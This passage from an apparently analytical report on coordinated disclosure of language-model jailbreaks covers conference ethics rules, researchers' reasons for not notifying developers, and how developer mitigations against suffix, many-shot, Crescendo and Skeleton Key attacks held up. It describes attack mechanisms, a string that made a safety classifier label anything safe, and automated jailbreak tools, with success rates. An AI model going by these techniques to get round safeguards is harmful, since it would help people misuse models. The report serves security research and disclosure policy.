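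Authors may also have told developers without saying so in the paper. Happe and Cito accept this and call an absent statement "a reporting gap, not an accusation". The audit relied on one main coder, but that matters less here than elsewhere in the audit. Coders could easily disagree about whether a paper weighs harms against benefits, but a sentence about contacting OpenAI is hard to miss, and two language models also checked.

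A survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, comes closer to jailbreak research. It covers 50 papers that use diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually refining a rough version, to attack other AI systems. Some teams released their code openly, some held it back for a time, and some included statements about disclosure. The survey doesn't count how many did each, and many of its papers concern images. Alotaibi and Ahmed decline to say which practice is right, but think the field would benefit from a more uniform norm.

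### What security conferences required in 2026

Conferences could set such a norm, because researchers need conferences to accept their papers. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences, and all six reserved the right to reject papers that broke their rules.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Mitigations for harms | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
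| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| NDSS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

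None of the six conferences made disclosure a condition of acceptance for every paper. According to Happe and Cito, several required it if the authors had found a vulnerability. Their comparison gives no deadline, so it doesn't show whether a team had to notify the vendor before submission, acceptance or publication.

Whether the disclosure rules cover jailbreaks depends on whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability". DeepSeek told CERT/CC that a jailbreak was not one, and an author who agrees could submit a jailbreak paper without notifying anyone, believing the rules didn't apply. Happe and Cito treat unreported bypasses as falling short of the rules, but their checklist for authors lists bypasses separately from vulnerabilities, which suggests that they don't expect authors to read the existing rules as covering bypasses.

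USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, had the most demanding rules of the six. Authors had to list mitigations or, failing that, the remaining risks, and analyse how the work affected its stakeholders, the people and organizations it could help or harm. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) also describes this analysis as an explicit part of the 2026 call for papers. An author who lists everyone affected by a jailbreak would almost certainly include the developer, so the analysis might prompt the author to notify the developer even where no rule requires it.

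But authors can complete such an analysis without contacting anybody. For the 2026 conference, USENIX required them to attest that they had read its ethics guidelines and considered the ethics of their research. For the 2025 conference, authors had to think thoroughly about ethics and act ethically, but they did not have to follow the guidelines precisely.

The rules on sharing code were firmer. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* threatens immediate rejection, even after acceptance, if authors do not share their data and programs publicly and permanently. Under the 2026 rules, authors who could not share something, such as dangerous material, had to explain why in an appendix. A team with a program that generates jailbreaks therefore had to justify keeping it private, but whether it had to tell the developer depended on what counts as a vulnerability. USENIX also wanted the material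 at submission, so a team that waited until acceptance to notify the developer could have given reviewers a working attack before the developer knew of it. Authors could ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opened on 12 August 2026.

USENIX's call for papers for its 2027 conference appears to have looser ethics requirements. Papers "must" include an appendix on open science, but an appendix on ethics is only "recommended". Unless the detailed submission rules are stricter, authors will be able to omit the section where they would normally report notifying developers.

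Much research on attacking AI models is never submitted to these conferences. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that their 50 papers come mainly from preprints and from machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, with comparatively few from security conferences. Researchers can post a preprint without a conference's permission, so even a strict conference rule would apply to them only if they later submitted the paper.

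NeurIPS authors have written statements about the broader impact of their work. Happe and Cito cite an earlier audit of those statements to argue that a norm does not by itself make researchers deal with harms. They expect the new security rules to have the same limitation, since authors can satisfy most of them by writing about risks. Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so auditing them can't show whether this prediction is right.

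### Why some authors notified nobody

A few authors state that they gave no notice. Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, trained a model to talk other models into harmful tasks. In *ADVERSA* (2026), he reports that it succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. He notified none of the three developers "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The successful prompts disguised harmful requests in ways that earlier papers had described.

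Alotaibi and Ahmed, who also wrote the diffusion survey, made the same choice with a more powerful attack. *REPRO* (2026) describes a program that combines and rewrites prompts until one works. They report that it succeeded on every request they tried, across 36 models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. That success rate may be too high, because the search could stop once the grading model passed a response, so any mistaken pass counted as a success.

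They give three reasons for not notifying the developers:

- The harmful requests came from public benchmarks on which the developers' models are continuously tested.
- The program's techniques came from published research.
- They did not release the full collection of successful attacks.

The second reason resembles Owiredu-Ashley's. An embargo achieves little if a technique is already public. But this is a much weaker argument against emailing the developer, who may know about the technique without knowing that it works on their latest model. For example, the jailbreak that the Berkeley team had copied from a public website still often worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

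*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that concealing its attack would do little good, since anyone who can write a prompt could carry it out. The researchers still sent OpenAI the full technical details, their results and the prompt templates before publishing.

The reason does hold when a developer already has the same attack and knows that it works on the same model. *ADVERSA* may come close to this case. Owiredu-Ashley used familiar disguises and ran only one conversation for each combination of task and model, so the companies might have learned little from his results. But he withheld the exact prompts because they could give attackers "operational uplift", and wording that would help attackers who had read the earlier papers would probably also help developers who had read them. He calls this withholding part of his "responsible disclosure policy". That phrase usually means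 telling the developer first, so an auditor who only searched for it would wrongly count the paper as one that reports notifying developers.

In their argument from benchmarks, Alotaibi and Ahmed confuse harmful requests with the attacks used to get them answered. A benchmark of this kind lists harmful requests, so a developer who tests on it learns which ones its model refuses as worded, but not which other wordings would get an answer. In the MLCommons tests, rewriting the same prompts with jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe responses. The argument would be sound if the developers were already running the same attacks on the same requests, but Alotaibi and Ahmed offer no evidence of this.

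Withholding the collection of attacks also protects less than it seems to, because Alotaibi and Ahmed released the program, its library of techniques and its starting prompts, and anyone with a suitable consumer graphics card can use them to produce a new collection. They promise to send their attacks, with the model versions and test dates, to any affected developer that asks. This is useful, but the developer has to find the paper first, and by then everybody else can have the program. In their June survey, they had advised researchers who build on diffusion attacks to consider contacting developers before release, particularly if an attack works on commercial models. *REPRO* is not a diffusion attack, but the advice seems to apply to it too.

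In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) say they believe their automated attack adds only "marginal risk over existing jailbreaks" and plan to release the code and trained models without restriction. They also report considerably more success than earlier methods, even against a commercially hosted model with its own detector. The attack could be more successful and still add little risk if existing jailbreaks already give criminals everything they need. Low added risk is an argument for publishing, but their ethics statement does not address whether to warn developers first.

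Their method builds on *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), by Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, who released their code only after contacting the providers of public AI assistants. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) goes further and reports coordinating with the makers of every model it tested, including the research groups behind two open model families. In 2023, nobody mentioned telling the smaller open-weight developers whose models the suffix attack had jailbroken.

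Neither Owiredu-Ashley nor Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the difficulty of reaching developers, which might be the most sympathetic reason for not notifying them. Notifying the makers of 36 models would have meant finding a working address at each company, and Rivasseau had trouble reaching even three. That difficulty would be a better excuse for a team that tried and got no reply than for one that never wrote.

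### Who decides whether an attack is new

Several of these reasons depend on whether the work is new, which authors judge for themselves. They have an incentive to judge it differently in different parts of a paper, because reviewers want new results but the ethics section is easier to write if nothing in the paper is new.

In the ethics section of *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that their techniques come from public research. In the results, however, they report that the program "frequently discovers novel combinations absent from the initial library", and that these combinations create weaknesses that are hard to predict from the separate techniques. They intend to notify developers in future when they find "previously unreported attack structures", but by their own description they seem to have found some already.

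They might answer that rearranging known parts does not create a new kind of attack. That is reasonable for a scientist classifying attacks, but a developer is more concerned with whether its defences stop the combination, since a filter that catches each disguise separately may miss two used together.

The developer is usually in a better position to judge whether an attack is new. It knows which attacks other people have reported privately or its own testers have found, and which mitigations it is about to deploy. It also has an incentive to say that a reported attack was already known, so its judgment shouldn't be final. But it can't assess an attack it hasn't seen. Anthropic could tell the UK's AI Security Institute that it knew of no earlier attack like Boundary Point Jailbreaking only because the institute had shared its results before publishing.

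## What developers changed after being told, and how well it held

A developer that has seen an attack can respond narrowly or broadly. A string block rejects the exact text in the report, or something very close to it. A technique block is meant to stop every prompt that uses the same trick, whatever the wording. A general defence is meant to stop attacks nobody has reported yet. For the maths tutor in the first section, a string block would reject the pupil's story about the shopkeeper, and a technique block would reject any story that needs the total of a bill. A general defence might check every reply for a final answer, however the pupil asked for it.

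Most of the changes that developers have described are technique blocks.

| Attack | What developers changed | Kind of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes (2023) | Several companies filtered the published strings | String block |
| Many-shot jailbreaking (2024) | Anthropic tested retraining and prompt changes, and protected its own systems in ways it did not specify | Technique block |
| Crescendo (2024) | Microsoft filtered whole conversations instead of single messages | Technique block |
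| Skeleton Key (2024) | Microsoft applied its existing prompt filter and updated Copilot | Technique block built on a general filter |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI built mitigations for this attack | Technique block |
| Amazon's Fable 5 report (2026) | Anthropic trained a new classifier | Technique block |

### The 2023 suffixes

Zou and colleagues expected their published strings to stop working but saw no clear way to block the technique behind them. Knight soon reported that the companies had blocked only the published examples.

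More than four months after the paper came out, Kolter (2023) demonstrated the attack live in a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. He asked GPT-3.5 how to hot-wire a car, and when he added a suffix to the question, the chatbot answered on the first try. He had warned the audience that the attack worked only about half the time, and he had chosen GPT-3.5 because GPT-4, though still vulnerable, was harder to attack.

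One success on stage proves that OpenAI had not fully blocked the technique on GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show how often the attack still worked. The July paper had reported a success rate of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Kolter's estimate of one in two apparently refers to single tries, so the two figures don't show that the attack became less effective.

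Claude had become harder to attack. Kolter said that something protected Claude 2 and that Anthropic had since extended it to the older Claude 1. His team could still break the model with some manual work. He thought an automatic search should always beat a person, so he concluded that his team's search wasn't good enough yet and had little confidence in the protection.

Kolter doubted that the companies had stopped anything except the exact string that had appeared in the press. As far as he knew, they had only added a filter for it, probably because so many people were pasting it in. If so, the publicity prompted even that filter, and the private notice achieved very little. He was guessing at the companies' reasons from outside, but he had no obvious motive to play down the effect of his own disclosure.

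Kolter said the technique itself had not been blocked because doing so would hurt performance too much. Researchers can train image classifiers to resist such attacks, but the training makes the classifiers so much worse that nobody considers it worthwhile. A separate safeguard classifier may not help much either. Days before the talk, Meta had released one called Llama Guard, and within hours Kolter's team had a string that made it label anything as safe. He said Meta had not designed it to resist such attacks.

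The approach also worked on models released after 2023. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reported that a stronger version succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4o and 66% on o3-mini.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic measured its own mitigations for many-shot jailbreaking in more detail. Anthropic's researchers first worked out how the attack gets stronger as the prompt gets longer. With *n* invented examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer is roughly

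C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets how strongly the model resists when there are few examples, α sets how fast that resistance falls as the attacker adds more, and K is the level at which the curve flattens.

Fine-tuning raised C but barely changed α, even when the researchers trained the model on examples of the attack itself, so it only delays the attack. If training multiplies C by *r*, an attacker needs r^(1/α) times as many examples to reach the same probability. With α at 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many. The researchers accept that this might be enough for a model that takes only short inputs. But they also found that an attacker can combine the examples with another jailbreak, which lowers C again and shortens the prompt.

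A lasting mitigation would have to reduce α or raise K, and none of the training methods did much of either. The team trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested the supervised version on prompts with up to thirty. A full attack uses hundreds, so the conclusion about very long prompts depends on the trend continuing.

Anthropic had more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model, and announced that one such technique had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. According to the paper, that test used prompts with 205 examples and requests involving deception, and the technique put a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt. The paper mentions no classifier in this test, so the warnings alone seem to account for the drop. A second method, which put examples of refusals before the prompt, only reduced the rate to 54%. Both methods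 just add text to the prompt, so it would have been hard to guess which would work without trying them.

The 2% is a laboratory result. The researchers left for future work the question of whether the warnings make the model less useful. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which mitigations it had put in place on its own systems, but it did say it was watching for variations that might evade detection. A year later, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) were still testing fine-tuning and input cleaning against the attack, alone and together, and found that each helped incrementally.

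### What a 2% success rate means

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attacker has better than even odds by the 35th attempt. The mitigation still makes a difference, because it raises the average number of attempts needed for a success from fewer than two to 50, which is a nuisance for someone typing by hand but only a small obstacle for someone using a program.

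The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, so its estimate may be too high or too low. The 2% could arise because one request in fifty always gets through and the other 49 never do. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request would then have a 2% chance of success however often they repeated it. The estimate could also be too high because a developer might suspend an account after a run of blocked attempts. An attacker who rewords the prompt after each refusal should do better than the formula predicts.

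A developer that wants to call an attack fixed should try each request many times, with fresh wording, and publish the share of requests that eventually get an answer. It should also say how many failures it tolerates before it intervenes. None of this is possible for an open-weight model on somebody else's computer, where the attacker can make as many attempts as the hardware allows.

### Microsoft's filters

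Because each message in a Crescendo attack looks harmless, Microsoft changed its input filter to examine the whole conversation. Microsoft found that giving this longer text to its existing detectors "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo".

Microsoft also added AI Watchdog, a detection system trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft argues that malicious instructions cannot influence the watchdog because it is separate from the chatbot. But Llama Guard was also separate, and a string written to target it was enough to defeat it, so separation probably protects a detector better against attacks aimed at the chatbot than against attacks aimed at the detector itself.

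For Skeleton Key, Microsoft relied on Prompt Shields, a filter it had switched on by default for the models it hosts in Azure's catalogue. Customers can adjust how severe a prompt must be before the filter blocks it, so two customers with the same filter could have quite different protection. Microsoft advised customers to choose the strictest setting.

Microsoft gave no success rates in either post, before or after the changes, so readers can't tell how much less effective Crescendo became against its products. Some uses of Crescendo still worked against other companies' models two years later. In 2026, Rivasseau's cipher attack did better against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when he combined it with Crescendo.

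### The classifier for Fable 5

The best published figure comes from Anthropic's response to Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the report and announced, 18 days after the government's directive, that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If 1% of attempts got through, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, but by Anthropic's account that success would be of little use to the attacker.

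The 99% figure comes from Anthropic. Only Anthropic has reported that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards favourably, and that verdict would not confirm the figure or show that the new version is better. Anthropic also did not say whether it had tried reworded versions of the technique, which would be the main test of whether it had blocked more than the examples in the report.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 and reproduce the same demonstration of an exploit. A blocked user may therefore still get much of the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the finding exposed nothing special about Fable 5. But it also means that the 99% measures how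 reliably Anthropic keeps Fable 5 from doing the work, and is weak evidence of how much harder an attacker's job became.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It expects people to find many minor ones and some that unlock a specific harmful behaviour. On 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### Learning a defence from a few examples

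Notifying developers about a jailbreak would have little value if they could block only the strings they had seen. In late 2024, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues) tested whether a developer could block more than that after seeing very few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on this kind of result when they argue that developers can act on reports.

The team chose six known attacks, including Skeleton Key, Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, and three models, each protected by an input filter based on Llama Guard 2. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update the defence. They tested it on new prompts from the same attacks and on unseen variants of those attacks.

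The best of their five methods was to retrain the filter on the imitations together with harmless prompts. With one example of each attack, this cut the average success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the original attacks and more than 15 for the altered ones. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. At a rate of 1.3%, 100 independent attempts still have a 73% chance of at least one success.

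Another method had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks, a more flexible form of string block. After one example, it reduced the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. Kolter's account of the companies' responses in 2023 fits this result.

These experiments support including at least one working prompt in a notice. They also suggest that a finder doesn't need to send a huge collection, because the developer can generate the rest.

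The defence would probably work less well in practice. Peng and colleagues designed the altered attacks themselves, and they warn that people who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks against it. The filter refused few additional harmless requests, but the team trained and tested it on the same collection of ordinary user messages, so it would probably refuse more on other messages. They also tested models from 2024 and attacks that were public by then. The defence also depends on someone noticing the attack, so the team suggests monitoring, encouraging disclosure and paying bounties.

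Responding quickly to misuse works best when each successful jailbreak does little harm and an attacker needs many of them. If a single answer could help someone build a weapon, updating the filter a day after the first misuse is too late. Advance notice is most valuable in these cases because it can reach the developer before anyone misuses the attack.

Later projects have tried to automate more of the updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against new attacks, compared with four for LlamaGuard, although the slowest case took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small filter in live use that its operators retrained over six rounds, using failures the system found in real traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that an untrained system's detection score rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after processing an average of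 about 90 adversarial prompts. The system also collects prompts from the internet and extracts new attack strategies from research papers.

Such systems could reduce the need for private notices because developers would learn about attacks anyway, but a notice lets them start work sooner. A filter that learns from live traffic can start only after somebody has used the attack, and one that learns from papers can start only when attackers can read them too.

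Anthropic has also worked on general defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters against universal jailbreaks, and people spent thousands of hours attacking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more efficient version. Alwin Peng, first author on the rapid-response paper, helped build the later classifiers. UK AISI, CAISI, FAR.AI and testers recruited through HackerOne all attacked versions of the system. Under these arrangements, the developer learns of any successful attack early, and the finder doesn't have to search for where to report it.

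UK AISI's automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic responded with mitigations for that particular attack. Developers still need to block individual techniques, even when they have general defences such as classifiers.

### Published attacks on newer models

If mitigations lasted, old attacks should mostly fail on new models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding tools to rebuild 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025, then ran them all on ten models with the same harmful requests and automated grader.

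| Model | Average success rate across 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% |

The averages don't show how widely success rates varied between attacks. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, half of the attacks never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. A developer could report either average as good progress even though an attacker using the most effective published attack would still get most of what they asked for.

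An attack's age was a poor predictor of whether it still worked. Two attacks from late 2023 and one from June 2025 failed every time on GPT-5.1, but one from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time. OpenAI could have read about that attack long before it released GPT-5.1, so publication alone evidently did not lead to an effective block.

The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 probably overstates the improvement. Most of the 30 attacks had done well against GPT-4 or GPT-4o in the original papers, and researchers tend to publish attacks that work on the models they test. An attack developed on GPT-5.1 from the start would probably succeed more than 29.5% of the time. GPT-5.1 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. The 30 attacks don't include the 2023 suffixes or the three attacks that Anthropic and Microsoft published in 2024.

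The project's results are also relevant to what a notice should contain. The tools took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into a working attack, so a company that receives only a draft can now test its models the same day. But across five attacks, versions built from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for versions built with the original code as well. A developer that tests its mitigation against the weaker version may overestimate how well the mitigation works.

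Fang and colleagues did not record which of the teams behind these attacks had notified developers. Someone could look this up in the papers and check whether models resist the reported attacks better than the others. Researchers may be more likely to report the attacks that worry them most, which could skew the comparison.

### Whether the notice caused the change

When a developer adds a mitigation after a notice, the work may already have been under way. Claude's resistance to the suffixes is an example. In tests run before publication, the July 2023 paper found that the attack succeeded on Claude 2 only 2.1% of the time, so Claude 2's protection was probably in place before Anthropic received the full method. The notice could have prompted Anthropic to extend that protection to Claude 1, but it might well have done so anyway once it had a better defence.

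Microsoft found in its own tests that GPT-4 resisted the Skeleton Key attack in ordinary use, apparently because the model distinguished the developer's standing instructions from the user's messages. A customer who saw the attack fail on GPT-4 after the announcement might have wrongly assumed that OpenAI had fixed the model in response.

Mitigations can also disappear. Kolter said that around October 2023 his team's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then withdraw it. The block later went away. He thought OpenAI had added a moderation model and removed it because it interfered with normal use, but he could not confirm this. The July notice would have seemed effective in an October test but not in the December demonstration. Neither result would have shown whether OpenAI had the suffixes in mind.

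Rivasseau had the same difficulty when Anthropic released a model with the protection he had recommended. In Peng and colleagues' tests, many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, although Anthropic had found that it worked on GPT-4. OpenAI may have acted on a briefing from Anthropic or on the public paper, or GPT-4o may have resisted the attack because of some unrelated difference from GPT-4.

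The link between a report and a developer's response is clearest for Fable 5, because Anthropic says it built the classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. But Anthropic built it only after the government had intervened, so the report's effect is hard to separate from the government's. The report determined what the classifier blocks, but if Amazon had told only Anthropic, Anthropic might have built the classifier later or not at all.

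To establish that a notice led to a mitigation, a finder and a developer would need to publish a fairly short record:

- the date on which the developer received the report, and whether it included working prompts or code
- the attack's success rate on a named version of the model just before that date
- the date and general nature of the change, with a statement of whether the developer had planned it before the report
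- success rates after the change for the original prompts and for new variants, and the share of harmless requests refused, all with the same grading as before

Readers would have to trust the developer's statement about earlier plans unless an outside auditor could see its internal records. The developer could leave out details that would help an attacker.

A comparison with a similar attack that nobody had reported would give stronger evidence that the notice caused the drop. In an invented example, the reported attack's success rate falls from 60% to 10%, while the unreported attack's falls from 60% to 40%. If general improvements to the model affected both attacks equally, they would explain about 20 points of the 50-point drop, and the notice may have caused the other 30 or so. The tester would have to tell the developer about the second attack as soon as the comparison was over.

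Sometimes the comparison arises without planning. In the case that CERT/CC coordinated in 2025, five companies were told about the jailbreaks 33 days before X was. If the success rate had fallen at those five during that time and stayed level at X, the notice would have been a likely explanation. To find out, a tester would only have had to run the same prompts on every service each day.

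## How long to wait before publishing

Recorded waits between telling a developer about a jailbreak and publishing it range from a few days to about seven months. Few researchers explain why they chose the wait they did, and several give only the month, not the day, for either the notification or the publication.

### The waits on record

Two of the longer waits followed notices sent to developers in 2025 and 2026. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UniAttack, a program that merges elements of several known jailbreaks into one prompt. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Essay Title" Tactic* describes a jailbreak that was reported through 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models.

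Two flaws that are not jailbreaks make useful comparisons. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce text it had memorized during training. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often work out the topic of their conversation.

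| Case | Notice | Publication | Interval | Exact or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | Earlier in the same week | 27 July 2023 | At most 4 days | Inferred from a newspaper report |
| Crescendo | About January 2024 | 2 April 2024 | 3 months | Interval stated, notice date inferred |
| Skeleton Key | After 18 April 2024 | 19 June 2024 (podcast) | At most 62 days | Inferred |
| CERT/CC's two jailbreaks | 6 March, 18 March and 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50, 38 and 17 days | Exact |
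| 0DIN's essay-title jailbreak | 13 March 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 218 days | Dates exact, recipient of the notice unclear |
| UniAttack | 21 January 2026 | June 2026 | 131 to 160 days | Notice exact, interval inferred |
| Rivasseau's cipher attack, first report to Anthropic | April 2026 | September 2026 | 124 to 182 days | Inferred from the months |
| Rivasseau's cipher attack, reports to all three companies | 20 May 2026 | September 2026 | 104 to 133 days | Notice exact, interval inferred |
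| *Not a jailbreak:* training-data extraction | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 90 days | Exact |
| *Not a jailbreak:* Whisper Leak | June 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 130 to 159 days | Publication exact, interval inferred |

The table is incomplete, partly because many researchers who notify developers don't say when they did. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) names six companies that received a notice and *PAST2HARM* (2026) names three, but neither gives dates. Software has the same problem. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an earlier framework for measuring how fast vendors respond. The framework's designers observed that vendors and coordinators seldom publish the dates it needs.

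Some of these intervals may not have been deliberate waits. Wang and colleagues sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic before submitting their paper, and described the disclosure process as "ongoing" at submission. They don't say they held the paper back for the developers' sake. The four or five months may simply be how long they took to finish the work and post it.

The 0DIN case has a similar ambiguity. Mike Takahashi found that seven models from six developers would help with making an illegal drug when he presented the request as a writing task. 0DIN rated the severity as low. It lists the case as "disclosed" on 13 March, but doesn't say whether that is when Takahashi told 0DIN or when 0DIN told the developers. Under its current terms, 0DIN can take two weeks to check a report and contacts the developer only after reaching an agreement with the finder, so the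 developers may have had less than 218 days' notice.

The terms in 0DIN's *bug bounty program*, last updated on 2 October 2026, include no deadline for flaws in models, though a developer who responds to a report about an application built on a model gets up to 120 days. 0DIN publishes a model flaw once it decides that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". If 0DIN had the same rule in 2025, the 218 days may reflect how long the jailbreak kept working. One of the seven models was the open-weight Llama 3.3, so 0DIN could only wait for most users to move to a newer model.

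### Ninety days for OpenAI

Nasr and colleagues followed the software convention. They told OpenAI about their findings on 30 August 2023 and allowed 90 days, which they describe as standard. Language Log's *Extracting training data from LLMs* dates the paper to 28 November, 90 days later. In July, the suffix team had shared its full method with OpenAI at most four days before publishing.

The extraction attack was easier to handle in one respect. As far as the researchers knew, it worked on only one commercial model, so a single company could deal with it. OpenAI appears to have done so within ninety days, at least on its own website. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried to repeat the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports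 that the attack still worked on a version of GPT-3.5 that Microsoft offered through Azure, so ninety days were apparently not enough for every service that ran the model.

The 90 days also don't include the time before the team notified OpenAI. The team found the flaw on 11 July and took 50 days to report it. During that time, in early August, several other people came across the same trick, and at least one posted about it. Like the team at first, they didn't realize that the text coming out was training data.

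### Whisper Leak

Whisper Leak works because chatbots send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece, so a program can learn which patterns go with which topics. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, notified providers in June 2025 and held their paper until November. By then, the responses were as follows:

| Provider | Response |
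|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fix in August 2025 |
| xAI | Fix in August 2025 |
| Mistral | Fix in September 2025 |
| Microsoft | Fix in October 2025 for models hosted on Azure |
| Several others, unnamed | Declined to make a fix, for various reasons |
| Several others, unnamed | No reply despite repeated follow-ups |

McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but their tests cover 28 models hosted by 11 companies, so they may have notified fewer than 28 companies. They don't name the providers that refused or didn't respond. Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), names the four that acted and doesn't mention the others, so someone who read only the announcement would think the notice had gone much better than it did.

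A strict 90-day deadline would have expired between 30 August and 28 September, depending on when in June the notices went out. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, would have missed it. The longer wait therefore protected Microsoft's Azure customers, but not users of the services that refused or never answered. McDonald and Bar Or write that they waited for "willing vendors". Stopping there was reasonable, since the other vendors had given no sign that another month would help.

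The providers that acted had a known defence to copy. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, had responded to a related attack in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each piece of an answer, and OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar. This padding weakened the attack but did not stop it. On a scale where 100% means perfect detection, it lowered the attack's score against one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to remove the practical risk from current methods.

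### An illustrative model

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The model below is an invented illustration, and its figures are not estimates of real harm.

Suppose a finder tells the developer about a jailbreak at week 0, and the developer fixes it at week *T*. Until then, the jailbreak does harm of *a* per week while it is secret and *b* per week once it is public. Secrecy has its own cost of *c* per week, because users go unwarned and other researchers can't work on a defence. If the finder publishes at week *w*, the total cost is

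(a + c) × w + b × (T − w), if publication comes before the fix

a × T + c × w, if publication comes with the fix or after it

With b = 10, c = 2 and T = 6, the totals are as follows.

| Harm while secret | Publish at once | Publish at week 6 | Publish at week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 60 | 18 | 30 |
| a = 9 | 60 | 66 | 78 |

Waiting for the fix reduces the total harm from 60 to 18 when few people know the jailbreak (a = 1). Waiting another six weeks after the fix adds 12 and has no benefit. If many people are already using the jailbreak (a = 9), publishing immediately is slightly better because secrecy protects almost nobody.

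Waiting is better whenever *b* is greater than *a* + *c*. Each week of delay before the fix then saves *b* − (*a* + *c*), which is 7 when *a* = 1. Because this saving is the same every week, the best publication date is either the first day or the day of the fix.

If no fix is coming, a six-week wait mostly postpones the harm. Over a year with a = 1, total harm is 520 if the researcher publishes at once and 478 if they publish at week 6. That reduction of 42 is the same as when a fix arrives at week 6, but it is only 8% of the total instead of 70%. Taken literally, the model then implies that never publishing is best, since harm is 3 a week under secrecy and 10 a week after publication. A researcher who publishes anyway must believe that secrecy does more harm than the model assumes, or that publicity will help somebody find a fix.

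A fixed deadline for publishing usually falls before the developer would otherwise finish the fix, so it makes sense only if it speeds up the fix. Suppose an unfixed jailbreak does 3 units of harm a week before it is published and 10 a week afterward, and a developer under no pressure would take 20 weeks to fix it. Waiting for the fix would then allow 60 units of harm. A six-week deadline would reduce that to 18 if the developer met it, but would raise it to 158 if the finder published at week 6 and the fix still took 20 weeks. If those are the only two outcomes, the deadline has to work more than 70% of the time to reduce the expected harm.

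### How well the model fits

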